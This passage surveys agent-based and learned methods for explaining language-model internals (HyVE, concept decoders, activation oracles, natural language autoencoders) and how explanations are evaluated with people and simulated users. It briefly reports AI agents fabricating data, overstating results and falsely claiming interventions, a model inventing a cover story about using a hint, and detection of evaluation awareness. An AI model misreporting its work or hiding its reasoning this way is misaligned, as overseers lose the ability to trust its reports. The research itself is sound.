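Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, apply a similar cycle to circuits. Their agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), starts with a circuit that has already been located and a few examples of the network's inputs and outputs. It then studies one component at a time:

1. **Observe.** HyVE plans what to measure, writes code to measure it and summarises the results.
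2. **Hypothesise.** It proposes what the component does.
3. **Validate.** It designs an intervention that could refute the proposal, writes the code and runs it.
4. **Return if refuted.** It goes back to the second step with a note of what the test ruled out.

One of the test networks reads a row of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the letters c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. Its circuit has two components. HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the first component's output for x was about 2.65 units from its outputs for other letters, which were within 0.07 units of one another. HyVE proposed that this component detects x.

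To test this, HyVE replaced the component's output for an x with its output for a c, and then did the reverse. The network behaved almost exactly as if the letters themselves had been swapped, with effects of 0.97 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is a complete switch. HyVE accepted the hypothesis and moved on to the second component, which works out the running fraction.

HyVE can try up to three hypotheses per component and is instructed to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation. If all three fail, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation. After studying every component, it assigns each a role and describes the task the whole circuit performs.

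### How good HyVE's explanations are

Researchers rarely know the correct explanation of a circuit in an ordinary model. Khan and colleagues therefore built the AgenticInterpBench benchmark from small networks that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs. It has 84 circuits with 163 components, and people labelled each component by tracing it to a step in the program. Using unfamiliar circuits also makes it harder for an agent to repeat published findings from memory, a problem that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) identifies.

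The benchmark has five roles. An indicator detects a property of one input, a mapper transforms each input separately, and a combiner merges several signals. An aggregator summarises information from several positions, and a router copies information from one position to another. The table shows HyVE's results with four language models.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
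|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct component roles | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The best score for roles, 79%, is only 15 points higher than always guessing the most common role for each component type would score. Guessing would reach 64% because a component's type narrows down its possible roles. All 43 attention heads in the benchmark are aggregators or routers, and the other 120 components are mappers, combiners or indicators.

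HyVE's best score for task descriptions, 83%, is also weak evidence that it understood the circuits, since an agent can often infer the task from the examples. Khan and colleagues gave the same material for 31 tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. Using the same underlying model, Claude Code and HyVE both described the task correctly 76.7% of the time. But Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases, and in four it never loaded the network.

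The written descriptions of components are a more direct test, and their best average grade was 0.59 out of 1. Two language models graded the descriptions, and Khan and colleagues used the lower of the two grades. On a sample, these grades agreed well with grades given by people.

The agents failed most often when validating their hypotheses. Khan and colleagues examined 17 components by hand and found that the hypotheses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini almost always followed from what the agent had observed, but the tests were less reliable. In one network that detects spam keywords, an agent proposed that a component combined information from earlier words, but tested only whether the component affected performance. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, although nearly half of its code failed to run, often because of mistakes such as giving an array the wrong shape. Claude's code usually ran,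 but its test plans were weaker. Newer models probably make fewer coding mistakes, but a test can run without errors and still check the wrong claim.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Three people compared HyVE's descriptions with the roles the researchers had established through their own interventions. When HyVE used Claude, eight descriptions were correct and two partly correct. With GPT-5.4, six were correct, three partly correct and one wrong. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got seven of the ten wrong. It often mistook activity that matched the answer for a cause of it, even when intervening on the component had little effect. This is only one circuit, but it suggests that good scores on small artificial networks may not carry over to real ones.

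### Predictive Concept Decoders

HyVE runs new experiments for every component. Another approach is to train a model to read the activity inside a network and answer questions about it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built such an assistant for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It has three parts:

- The **encoder** compares the network's activity at each token with 32,768 learned concepts.
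- The **concept list** keeps the 16 concepts that match most strongly at that token and discards the rest.
- The **decoder**, an adapted copy of the network, reads the list and a person's question, then writes an answer.

The encoder does not receive the question, so it has to pick concepts that are useful for many questions. It passes a list of these concepts to the decoder, which has no other information about the original activity. A separate system describes each concept, which lets people check what an answer might be based on.

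Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder together on web text. The network processed part of a passage, and the decoder had to predict the next part from the concept list. This required no human labels, because the right answer was the actual next part of the passage. They then trained the decoder to answer questions about the network's assumptions about its users, such as their employment or marital status.

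In one test, researchers gave the network a hard question about prime numbers and a "top-secret" hint containing the answer. When asked directly whether it had used a shortcut, the network tended to invent a clever mathematical trick. The decoder was much better at revealing the hint. It did best when the researchers removed the concept list and gave it the network's full activity, but without the list they could no longer trace the decoder's answer.

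The list did better in a test with harmful requests disguised as part of a dream. When asked what the network was thinking about, the decoder identified the harmful action 50% of the time. No other method, including asking the network itself, exceeded 30%.

The concepts can also help people judge a surprising answer. Llama's stated reason for refusing dangerous requests is usually the user's safety, but the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability in about half of cases. A concept whose description included legal contexts was among the most active for 48 of the 50 requests. This is evidence that the network represents something about the law, but not that legal concerns cause the refusals. The description also mentions full stops, so the concept may be active on many harmless requests too.

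The evidence is better for Llama's well-known mistake of answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder's output sometimes described the network as processing dates, and date concepts were active in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had corrected the mistake by suppressing neurons related to dates, which provides causal evidence that a list of active concepts does not.

More training alone may not improve the concepts. Their interpretability scores began to level off around 100 million tokens, and ordinary sparse autoencoders that kept 50 features eventually scored higher.

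### Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called activation oracles, to take another model's activity as input and answer any question about it without a concept list. They tested one on 20 models that had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals.

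That is a large improvement, but the oracle was still wrong about four times out of five. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess when they should be unsure and that they don't show how the model reached its answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the model's activity and base its answer on that text, without learning anything else about the model. The secret-word test guards against this because the word never appears in the text.

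Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activity without waiting for a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to turn activity into a description and a second to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training reduces

‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activity and ĥ is the rebuilt version. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in activity.

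People can edit these descriptions to test them. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its activity at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activity. When they added the difference to the model's activity, it ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This shows that the description captured something that affected the output.

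The descriptions have also helped developers investigate a fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker, so the researchers looked for and found training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

The descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that do not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes, trusting claims more when they recur at several tokens, and confirming claims with other methods. A good reconstruction score offers only limited protection against false details, because a description can help rebuild the activity simply by quoting the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that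 a version reading 12 positions at once quoted 11.2 tokens in a row on average. The last 12 tokens of text alone recovered 64% of the variation, compared with about 80% for the full system. The researchers do not consider this a major problem so far, because the version did well on their other tests.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the more basic objection that descriptions of a model's activity can identify a difference between two situations without showing that the difference is a belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had concluded that the method can detect a model's unspoken belief that it is being evaluated, because the descriptions mentioned being tested more often when a situation looked more like a test. But activity that only registered an artificial prompt or the format of a benchmark would change in the same way.

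### The work that remains with people

Agents can produce results faster than people can check them. *You and Your Research Agent* (2025), the interpretability company Goodfire's account of its own experience, calls human verification the main bottleneck. The company's agent, Scribe, rediscovered a feature in a genetics model that Goodfire's researchers had already found. Agents were good at suggesting follow-up experiments, but they were also too optimistic. Some generated artificial data when a bug blocked the real experiment, presented poor results as promising, or mistook errors for breakthroughs.

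Goodfire uses other agents as critics to catch such problems, but critics can also make mistakes. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about a system for checking automated research, describes agents that claimed to have switched off components when their code showed they hadn't. Someone who reads only the agents' written account would miss this. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible so that people can review them.

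*Automating Interpretability with Agents* compared how well an agent, a simpler automated method and human experts described features of a language model. The agent only matched the simpler method's scores, and the experts scored below both. If this holds more widely, people may contribute more by choosing questions and judging evidence than by writing descriptions.

Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by the engineer Johnny Lin, helps researchers share the work of explaining a model's internals. It lets people search more than 50 million features and other internal patterns. A researcher can see which texts activate a feature, try new texts, and change the feature's strength to see how the model responds. Each feature has its own page, and users can share links and lists so that others can test their findings. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced that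 Neuronpedia was working with Anthropic to offer these autoencoders to the public.

Whether a system is collaborative depends on what people can do once the work has started.

| System | What people contribute along the way | Type |
|---|---|---|
| MechRL and feature-discovery agents | Nothing | Automated |
| MAIA and HyVE | Nothing after supplying a question or circuit | Automated |
| Concept decoders and activation oracles | Questions, which can follow up on earlier answers | Collaborative if people follow up |
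| Natural language autoencoders | Edits to a description, which they can test on the model | Collaborative when people test edits |
| Scribe | Plans, discussion of results and changes of direction | Collaborative as an assistant, automated when unsupervised |

Developers could also train assistants to work better with people. The essay *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* suggests asking assistants for claims that people can test, and rewarding the assistants according to how well people perform after reading their answers.

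### A doctor who corrects the model

All of these systems assume a user who knows something about neural networks, or at least wants to study one. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, proposes a system for experts in other fields. A general practitioner might ask why a model suspects iron deficiency and learn that it associated the patient's tiredness with a condition common in that age group. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a group in which the assumption doesn't hold, and says so. An agent would then:

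1. turn the doctor's objection into a hypothesis about the model's internals;
2. locate the features or circuits responsible;
3. compare ways of editing them and predict the side effects;
4. change the model permanently;
5. check the change on other cases and report back to the doctor.

This would be fully collaborative, because the doctor's knowledge would change both the explanation and the model. Barez judges an explanation by whether it helps an expert catch errors, and sees concept decoders and activation oracles as possible parts of the system. Nobody has yet built the whole system that the agenda proposes. *Interpretability without actionability* concludes that mechanistic methods cannot correct language models' errors, so the fourth step may fail.

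A mistaken correction is also more serious when the edit is permanent. In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and breathlessness after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, and the proposed correction would make it give more weight to jet lag. But breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, so this edit could endanger later patients. The fifth step would have to catch such errors, but HyVE's results suggest that agents have the most trouble designing and running the right test.

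## How is collaborative explanation evaluated?

When a doctor corrects a model's reasons for suspecting iron deficiency, researchers can check whether the model's explanation was accurate, whether the doctor understood it, or whether later patients get better diagnoses. These checks need different experiments, and a system can pass one and fail another.

### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) objected that much research on explanation relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted evaluations into three levels by how closely each resembles real use.

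| Level | Who takes part | Example with the diabetes network |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users doing the real task | Doctors diagnose patients with and without explanations |
| Human-grounded | People, often without expertise, doing a simpler task | Volunteers predict the network's output for new patients |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Software counts the rules in an explanation |

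Application-grounded evaluation gives the most direct evidence because it tests the system on its intended task, but it takes up experts' time. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones people have written, since a doctor might find a colleague's note just as helpful.

Human-grounded studies are cheaper and can include more people. In the simplest kind, people see two explanations and pick the better one. The results may not carry over to real work, because a volunteer with ten minutes to study a chart works under different conditions from a doctor at a bedside.

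Functionally grounded tests are the least expensive, and researchers can repeat them whenever they change a system. SimXAI's tests of parsing and faithfulness to tool output belong at this level. These tests measure a proxy, a property that stands in for usefulness to people, and researchers have to show that the two are related. A count of rules, for example, is informative only if people understand shorter lists better. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest finding out which proxies suit which uses by building a large table that records how well each explanation method worked on each real task.

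### What researchers measure

Studies with people usually report one or more of five outcomes.

| Outcome | What researchers record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | How often a person correctly predicts the model's output | Whether the person knows why the model gives that output |
| Error detection | How many of the model's mistakes or planted faults a person finds | Faults of a kind that nobody planted |
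| Task performance | How good the person's final decisions are | Whether the person understands the model |
| Reliance | How often a person accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones | Why the person accepted or rejected them |
| Satisfaction | How people rate the explanation | Whether the explanation is true or useful |

Measuring reliance takes two numbers, the share of right answers a person accepts and the share of wrong answers they accept, because a single accuracy figure can hide a large change. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no answers for 100 patients, and 80 of the answers are right. Without explanations, a doctor accepts 70 of the 80 right answers and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones, so 85 of her decisions are right. With explanations, she accepts all 80 right answers but rejects only two wrong ones, so 82 of her decisions are right. Her accuracy falls by three points, while the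 share of wrong answers she accepts rises from 25% to 90%.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) provides a widely used questionnaire for measuring satisfaction, the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. After working with the explanations, users rate, for instance, whether an explanation has enough detail, seems complete, and lets them judge when to trust the system. The paper distinguishes satisfaction from goodness, which independent judges assess with a checklist, as the CXAI researchers did with their website's entries.

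Hoffman and colleagues checked whether good explanations scored higher than bad ones on the questionnaire. Experts wrote good explanations of how cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone directions work, and the researchers wrote bad versions that were sparse and partly wrong. Eight volunteers gave the good versions an average score of 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large, but with so few people it was only marginally significant. The good and bad versions were also easy to distinguish. An unfaithful explanation that is detailed and well written would probably score high.

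The questionnaire is tied to a larger hypothesis that good, satisfying explanations improve a user's mental model, which in turn leads to appropriate trust and better performance. Later work suggests testing each of these links separately. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) describes a study in which users' ratings fell after they took a test of their mental model. It also cites research that found that neither ratings nor mental model tests were good predictors of how much explanations helped people and AI perform together.

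### How to score a simulatability test

Simulatability tests take two forms. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for an input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output for an altered version of that input.

Forward test scores are easy to misread. In an invented example, volunteers study charts for some of the diabetes patients, then predict whether the network will label each of 100 new patients high or low risk. They get 84 right, but the network labels 80 of the patients low risk, so answering "low" every time would get 80 right. The network's labels also match the true diagnosis for 90 patients, so a doctor who ignored the charts and diagnosed every patient correctly would get 90.

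Researchers can remove both shortcuts by choosing the test patients so that each combination is equally common.

| | Network says high risk | Network says low risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Network is right** | 25 patients | 25 patients |
| **Network is wrong** | 25 patients | 25 patients |

Always answering "low" now scores 50%, and so does diagnosing every patient correctly. Suppose the volunteers score 66% on this set, and a control group that sees the same example patients and network labels but no charts scores 58%. The charts added eight percentage points, and the other eight points above chance came from seeing examples.

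An explanation can also reveal the answer that volunteers are supposed to predict. If they see the chart for the patient whose label they are predicting, they can add up the bars and read off the result. They would score close to 100% but might be unable to predict the next patient's label. The charts therefore have to come from patients who aren't in the test. In counterfactual simulation, the explanation must not have already described the alteration.

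Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used most of these safeguards. They tested 32 undergraduates on neural networks that judged film reviews or predicted income from census records. The students predicted the networks' outputs before and after seeing explanations from one of five methods. On the census records, LIME raised the students' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from an average of 70.7%. In counterfactual tests, a method that compares each case with a similar known one raised their accuracy by 9.5 points from 63.1%.

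Those were the only two statistically significant improvements among 20 comparisons. At the usual threshold, about one in 20 would appear significant by chance. These comparisons overlap, though, because the researchers grouped the same answers in two ways. Students' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them in the counterfactual test. An explanation that combined several methods was among the best rated but produced no clear improvement.

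The forward test had no separate control group. The students saw the same examples again, this time with explanations, and then predicted the same cases again, so any improvement could come partly from repetition. A group that saw the examples twice without explanations would have shown how much repetition alone improved the predictions.

### Do a language model's own explanations help?

A language model's explanation of its own answer might help people predict what the model will do next, even if the explanation is unfaithful. In January 2026, Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested this with yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

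Twenty-eight volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question. They did this first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, then with it. The researchers created the related questions in several ways because an explanation might help volunteers predict the effect of one kind of change to the question but not another.

| How the question changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
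|---|---|---|
| Extra facts added | 76% | 82% |
| A key term replaced, such as "car" with "sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| A quantity changed, such as "all birds" to "some birds" | 82% | 84% |
| An assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| New question written by a language model (average of three sets) | 53% | 53% |
| **Overall** | **61.4%** | **63.4%** |

The overall gain is two correct predictions in every 100. The researchers scored 100 questions for each kind of change, with three sets for the last kind, so gains of two to six points could easily be due to chance. As in Hase and Bansal's test, the volunteers were also seeing each problem for the second time.

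Their confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, even though the predictions were barely more accurate. That would be a worrying result for a tool meant to help people decide when to trust a model.

The volunteers' written reasons suggest when explanations help. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives free school lunches to eligible pupils, and a volunteer could apply that criterion to a new question about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations didn't cover the condition that had changed, and some were misleading. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

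Hong and Roth also gave the task to language models, which benefited much more from the explanations than people did. A weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The comparison with people isn't exact, because the language models also predicted the answers of two other systems and could decline to guess. Even so, someone who had run only the automated test would have greatly overestimated how much the explanations help people.

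Other automated tests have given conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations helped a second language model predict the behaviour of every model tested. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no benefit for two Qwen models, whichever of five language models made the predictions. After training to explain themselves better, the Qwen models gave specific and confident accounts of what would change their answers. These accounts helped weak predictors but, because they were often wrong, hurt strong ones. The two papers used different tasks, which may explain the disagreement. If so, a single score for self-explanation means little unless the reader knows which questions were used to measure it.

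### When the person is part of the method

In all of these tests, everyone in a given condition sees the same explanation of the same case. In a conversation, the person's replies are part of the method. Kim and colleagues, who proposed agentic interpretability, call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Two people in the same condition therefore effectively receive different treatments. Even experts who trained together may prefer different kinds of explanation, and small changes in wording can lead a language model to respond quite differently.

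This also slows development. An engineer who wants a faster version of SHAP can run it overnight and compare its output with the old version's. Someone improving a teaching conversation needs to test it on learners, and can't reuse them as beginners once they have learned about the model.

Kim and colleagues propose judging conversations by their results. Their scheme uses a concept function

f(x, y) = c

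where x is an input to the model, y is its output and c is the property of interest. The property can come from people, such as whether an answer is correct, or from the model, such as whether the model would rate an answer as good. The scheme then covers two goals.

**Improving the model.** The person wants the model M to do better on a property that people have defined. For example, M's replies might indicate that it performs poorly on a code base because it lacks a good grasp of the code, and suggest adding the documentation to its instructions. The developer adds it, producing a new version, M′. Researchers then compare the average of f(x, M′(x)) with the average of f(x, M(x)). If f is 1 when code passes its tests and 0 when it fails, averages of 0.72 for M′ and 0.60 for M mean that 12 more programs in every 100 pass. The scheme also limits how far M′ may differ from M in other ways,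 since the developer could otherwise switch to a better model.

**Learning from the model.** The person wants to understand a property that the model defines, such as which answers it rates as good. Suppose the model's explanation is that it rates flowery answers higher. The person then predicts which new answers it will rate as good, and researchers run the model to check. The score is the share of cases in which the person's prediction ĉ equals the true value c. This is a simulatability test, so it needs the same protection against guessing. When nobody can look up the true value, as with some chess strategies, researchers can instead measure whether the person plays better afterwards.

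The first goal can be criticized for testing only whether the model improved, since ordinary engineering might achieve that without any explanation. Kim and colleagues accept that other methods may work as well or better. Comparison with a control group of developers who improve the model without its advice would show what the conversation added.

The second goal gives better evidence of understanding, and its answers come from running the model. If a model describes its preferences wrongly, learners will predict them badly.

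The 2026 paper *Interpreting Agentic Systems* criticises the proposal on grounds of reproducibility, mostly restating difficulties that Kim and colleagues had already named. Its criticism is strongest against conclusions drawn from one transcript. Although researchers can't repeat a conversation exactly, they can run a repeatable study by assigning people at random to a conversation or a static explanation, fixing the model version and the time allowed, giving everyone the same test, and comparing the averages. Because conversations vary so much, such a study needs more participants than a test of charts. The paper also recommends benchmarks with planted failures, which would help here because every participant would be looking for the same known fault, whatever questions they asked.

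### Simulated users and language-model judges

Software can stand in for people in two ways. A simulated user takes the learner's side of a conversation or tries to do the task, and an automated judge scores the result. Both let researchers run hundreds of trials in the time it takes to recruit a few volunteers, and rerun the same trials after every change.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes an early version, SimEvals, that didn't need a language model. Researchers train a small program on the information a person would receive, including the explanation, and measure how well it does the person's task. They then check whether the explanations that help the program also help people. The paper made this comparison using Hase and Bansal's human results for forward simulation and its own Mechanical Turk study for finding bugs in data. If the program fails,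 that suggests the explanation lacks the necessary information, but success shows only that the information is there, and people may still overlook it.

Testing conversational explanations in simulation requires a simulated user that can talk, and *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* tested a chatbot with one. The chatbot explains definitions that another system has learned from examples, using provenance, which is a record of where data came from and what a system did with it. The other system learned one definition, "Oscar-winning actor", from Leonardo DiCaprio and Meryl Streep as positive examples and Keanu Reeves and Harrison Ford as negative ones.

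In one study, a language model played six characters, including an AI engineer, a business strategist and a curious citizen. The study used ten definitions and allowed three turns per conversation. One character, a data skeptic, asked what happens to an actor who was nominated but didn't win, and then about one who won for something other than acting. A separate language model read each conversation and scored it from 1 to 5 on seven criteria.

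| Criterion | Lowest average for a character | Highest average for a character |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and fidelity | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Relevance and focus | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Clarity and structure | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Suitability for the character | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Depth and completeness | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Transparency | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Engagement and intuition | 3.2 | 4.0 |

The business strategist's conversations scored lowest, or tied for lowest, on every criterion except transparency. The developers found this weakness without recruiting anyone, and can now work on it. But the test did not measure whether anybody learned anything. The language model playing the curious citizen already had information about what an Oscar is and probably about how machine learning works, so its questions may not be the ones a real citizen would need to ask.

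The study also didn't compare its scores with human ones. It relied on earlier research in which language-model judges agreed closely with human experts in judging conversations. Its researchers acknowledge that the characters may not behave like real people. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which also uses language models to test how interpretable other models are, leaves open how well its tests measure what people understand.

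Checking a stand-in means giving people and software the same material and comparing their responses. Raw agreement can flatter the software. In Hong and Roth's study, the language model's yes-or-no predictions matched the volunteers' about 60% of the time. If both said "yes" half the time, they would match in 50% of cases by luck, so agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, would be

(0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20

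To choose the better of two explanations, a developer may only need software that ranks them in the same order as people do, even if it doesn't match people case by case. SimEvals is designed for this weaker kind of agreement. Agreement of either kind on one task doesn't guarantee agreement on another. The language models that graded descriptions in AgenticInterpBench agreed well with people, but the one that predicted GPT-4's answers did not.

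### Can an agent reproduce published research?

Explanations of circuits are also hard to evaluate because there is often no known right answer. One approach is to compare an agent's explanations with published expert explanations. Haklay and colleagues tried this on six tasks in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026) and found reasons to distrust the comparison.

| Task | Network | Parts in the circuit | Published groups |
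|---|---|---|---|
| Say who receives a gift | GPT-2 Small | 18 attention heads | 6 |
| Say who receives a gift | Pythia-160M | 14 attention heads | 7 |
| Give a year later than the one stated | GPT-2 Small | 8 attention heads, 4 blocks of neurons | 2 |
| Complete an acronym | GPT-2 Small | 8 attention heads | 3 |
| Recall an object's colour | GPT-2 Medium | 27 attention heads | 3 |
| Recall what is in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 attention heads | 4 |

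The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, received each circuit's parts and 20 example prompts. It could see which words a head attended to, translate the head's output into the words it made more likely, and use activation patching. In each round, it analysed the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and designed new experiments. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per part. Claude then grouped parts that seemed to do the same job.

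For comparison, the researchers gave the same model a fixed set of results and asked for an explanation in one pass. GPT-5 judged which published description each explanation matched. Both systems did fairly well but did not consistently reach the experts' level. The agent did about as well as the one-pass version, so being free to experiment gave it no consistent advantage.

That result could mean that the experiments were useless, or that the comparison fails to measure their value. Haklay and colleagues found several problems that support the second interpretation.

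**Some published labels are doubtful.** Experts described one head in Pythia as attending to the previous word. On 150 passages of general text, it attended most to the previous word only 42% of the time. The head may behave more regularly on the original prompts, but the agent's experiments didn't show a consistent pattern either. In the box task, experts put 40 heads in one group that supposedly fetches the right object. Across 500 examples, one of these heads attended most to the right object 90% of the time and another only 2%. An agent could lose marks for describing the second head accurately.

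**The model may have memorised the answers.** When the researchers asked Claude about the gift circuit in GPT-2, without letting it run any experiments, it listed the roles and numbers of many of the circuit's heads. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. Nothing in the agent's ordinary work showed this, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task, mostly used different terms from the published ones, and still made mistakes. Claude did not recall the box circuit, but it guessed a similar overall procedure from the example alone.

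To find out how much memory mattered, the researchers corrupted the experimental results. They mixed each real result with a shuffled copy:

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The evidence is intact at α = 0 and useless at α = 1. An agent that worked only from memory would do equally well at both. Accuracy fell substantially once α passed 0.7, so the systems used the evidence. Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, either because the systems could still make out the pattern or because they filled the gaps from memory. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

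**The score doesn't measure how the agent reached its answer.** While studying one head in the gift circuit, the agent replaced the people in the prompts with a company and its client, and concluded that the head works only for human names. The one-pass version couldn't run such a test. The judge only compared the agent's final description with a published one, so the test received no credit. Reviewers can also examine the process itself. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents MechEvalAgent, which reviews interpretability research by running the code as well as reading the write-up. Its criticisms were more specific than those of human reviewers, and it found a broken file in one human-written project.

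### Testing explanations by swapping parts

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the network. An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it looks and another that determines what it passes on. The researchers swap each set separately, run 40 examples, and measure how far the network's predictions for the next word move. The distance between two heads is the average of the two effects:

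distance = ½ (change from swapping where they look + change from swapping what they pass on)

A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head as

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the head's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means the head seems to belong elsewhere. The table gives average scores for the five tasks the researchers report.

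| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Gift, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronym | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colour | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on all five tasks. The experts' groups were clearly better on three of them, so the labels contain information even if some are wrong. The agent again had no consistent advantage over the one-pass version. Results varied a lot between runs, and the best run on the acronym task scored 0.30, well above the experts' score. A researcher could use the score to pick the best of several runs.

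In four of the five tasks, groupings that scored higher also tended to match the published ones more closely, but there was almost no relationship for Pythia. The test covers only attention heads. It checks which heads belong together but not the description of what they do, so an agent could group the heads perfectly and still explain every group incorrectly.

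## Do people understand and decide better after interacting with explanations?

The user studies of TalkToModel and SimXAI mainly tested how well each system supplied information. Other controlled studies have measured what people understand afterwards, how well they decide, and whether they notice when a model is wrong. Their results conflict, partly because each study used a different kind of "conversation" and compared it with a different alternative.

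### Understanding the model

The clearest gains come from an experiment in which a person secretly played the chatbot. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* recruited 120 people who had never taken part in explainable AI research, almost half of them from the humanities. Participants saw five photographs that three image classifiers had labelled identically. Only the explanations differed, so they had to use these to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new images. For example, one network might have recognised a Siamese cat by its head and body, while another relied partly on the background. The explanations came from LIME or from Grad-CAM, which computes a heatmap from a network's gradients.

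Half of the participants then discussed another example with what they believed was an AI system, but a machine learning expert typed the replies. The other half spent 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation, rereading the same material. Everyone then retook the original test.

| Explanation | Activity | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Conversation | 38% | 53% |
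| LIME | Rereading | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM | Conversation | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM | Rereading | 81% | 79% |

Guessing would score 33%. Trust in the explanations also rose by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale among people who had a conversation, but hardly changed among those who reread the material.

This is good evidence that people benefit from asking an expert questions. Many of the questions were basic, such as what a deep learning model is or how the explanation method works. Participants could not have answered most of these by rereading the page, so a written introduction might have provided some of the same benefit. The researchers also chose photographs for which the better classifier had the more sensible explanation, so participants learned to use explanations that the researchers already knew to be informative.

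*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* describes an experiment in which 200 lay participants learned to predict whether a model would put a person's income above $50,000. They were split into two groups with access to the same content. For each practice case, one group received a written report that answered every available question, while the other clicked on questions in a list and the answers appeared in a chat window. Both groups then predicted the model's output for a set of cases without any explanations.

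People who chose their own questions did significantly better than those who read the report (p = 0.004). The reported test statistic implies that a random person from the first group would beat a random person from the second about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Yet the people who chose their questions felt no more confident and did not think they understood the model any better.

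The researchers also compared the 15 people in the chat group who improved most with 15 who improved little or not at all. Those who improved most asked more often what would happen if a single feature changed, usually after finding out which features mattered most. Both groups rated the answers to these what-if questions the least useful, so a designer who relied on users' ratings might have removed the questions that the best learners used most.

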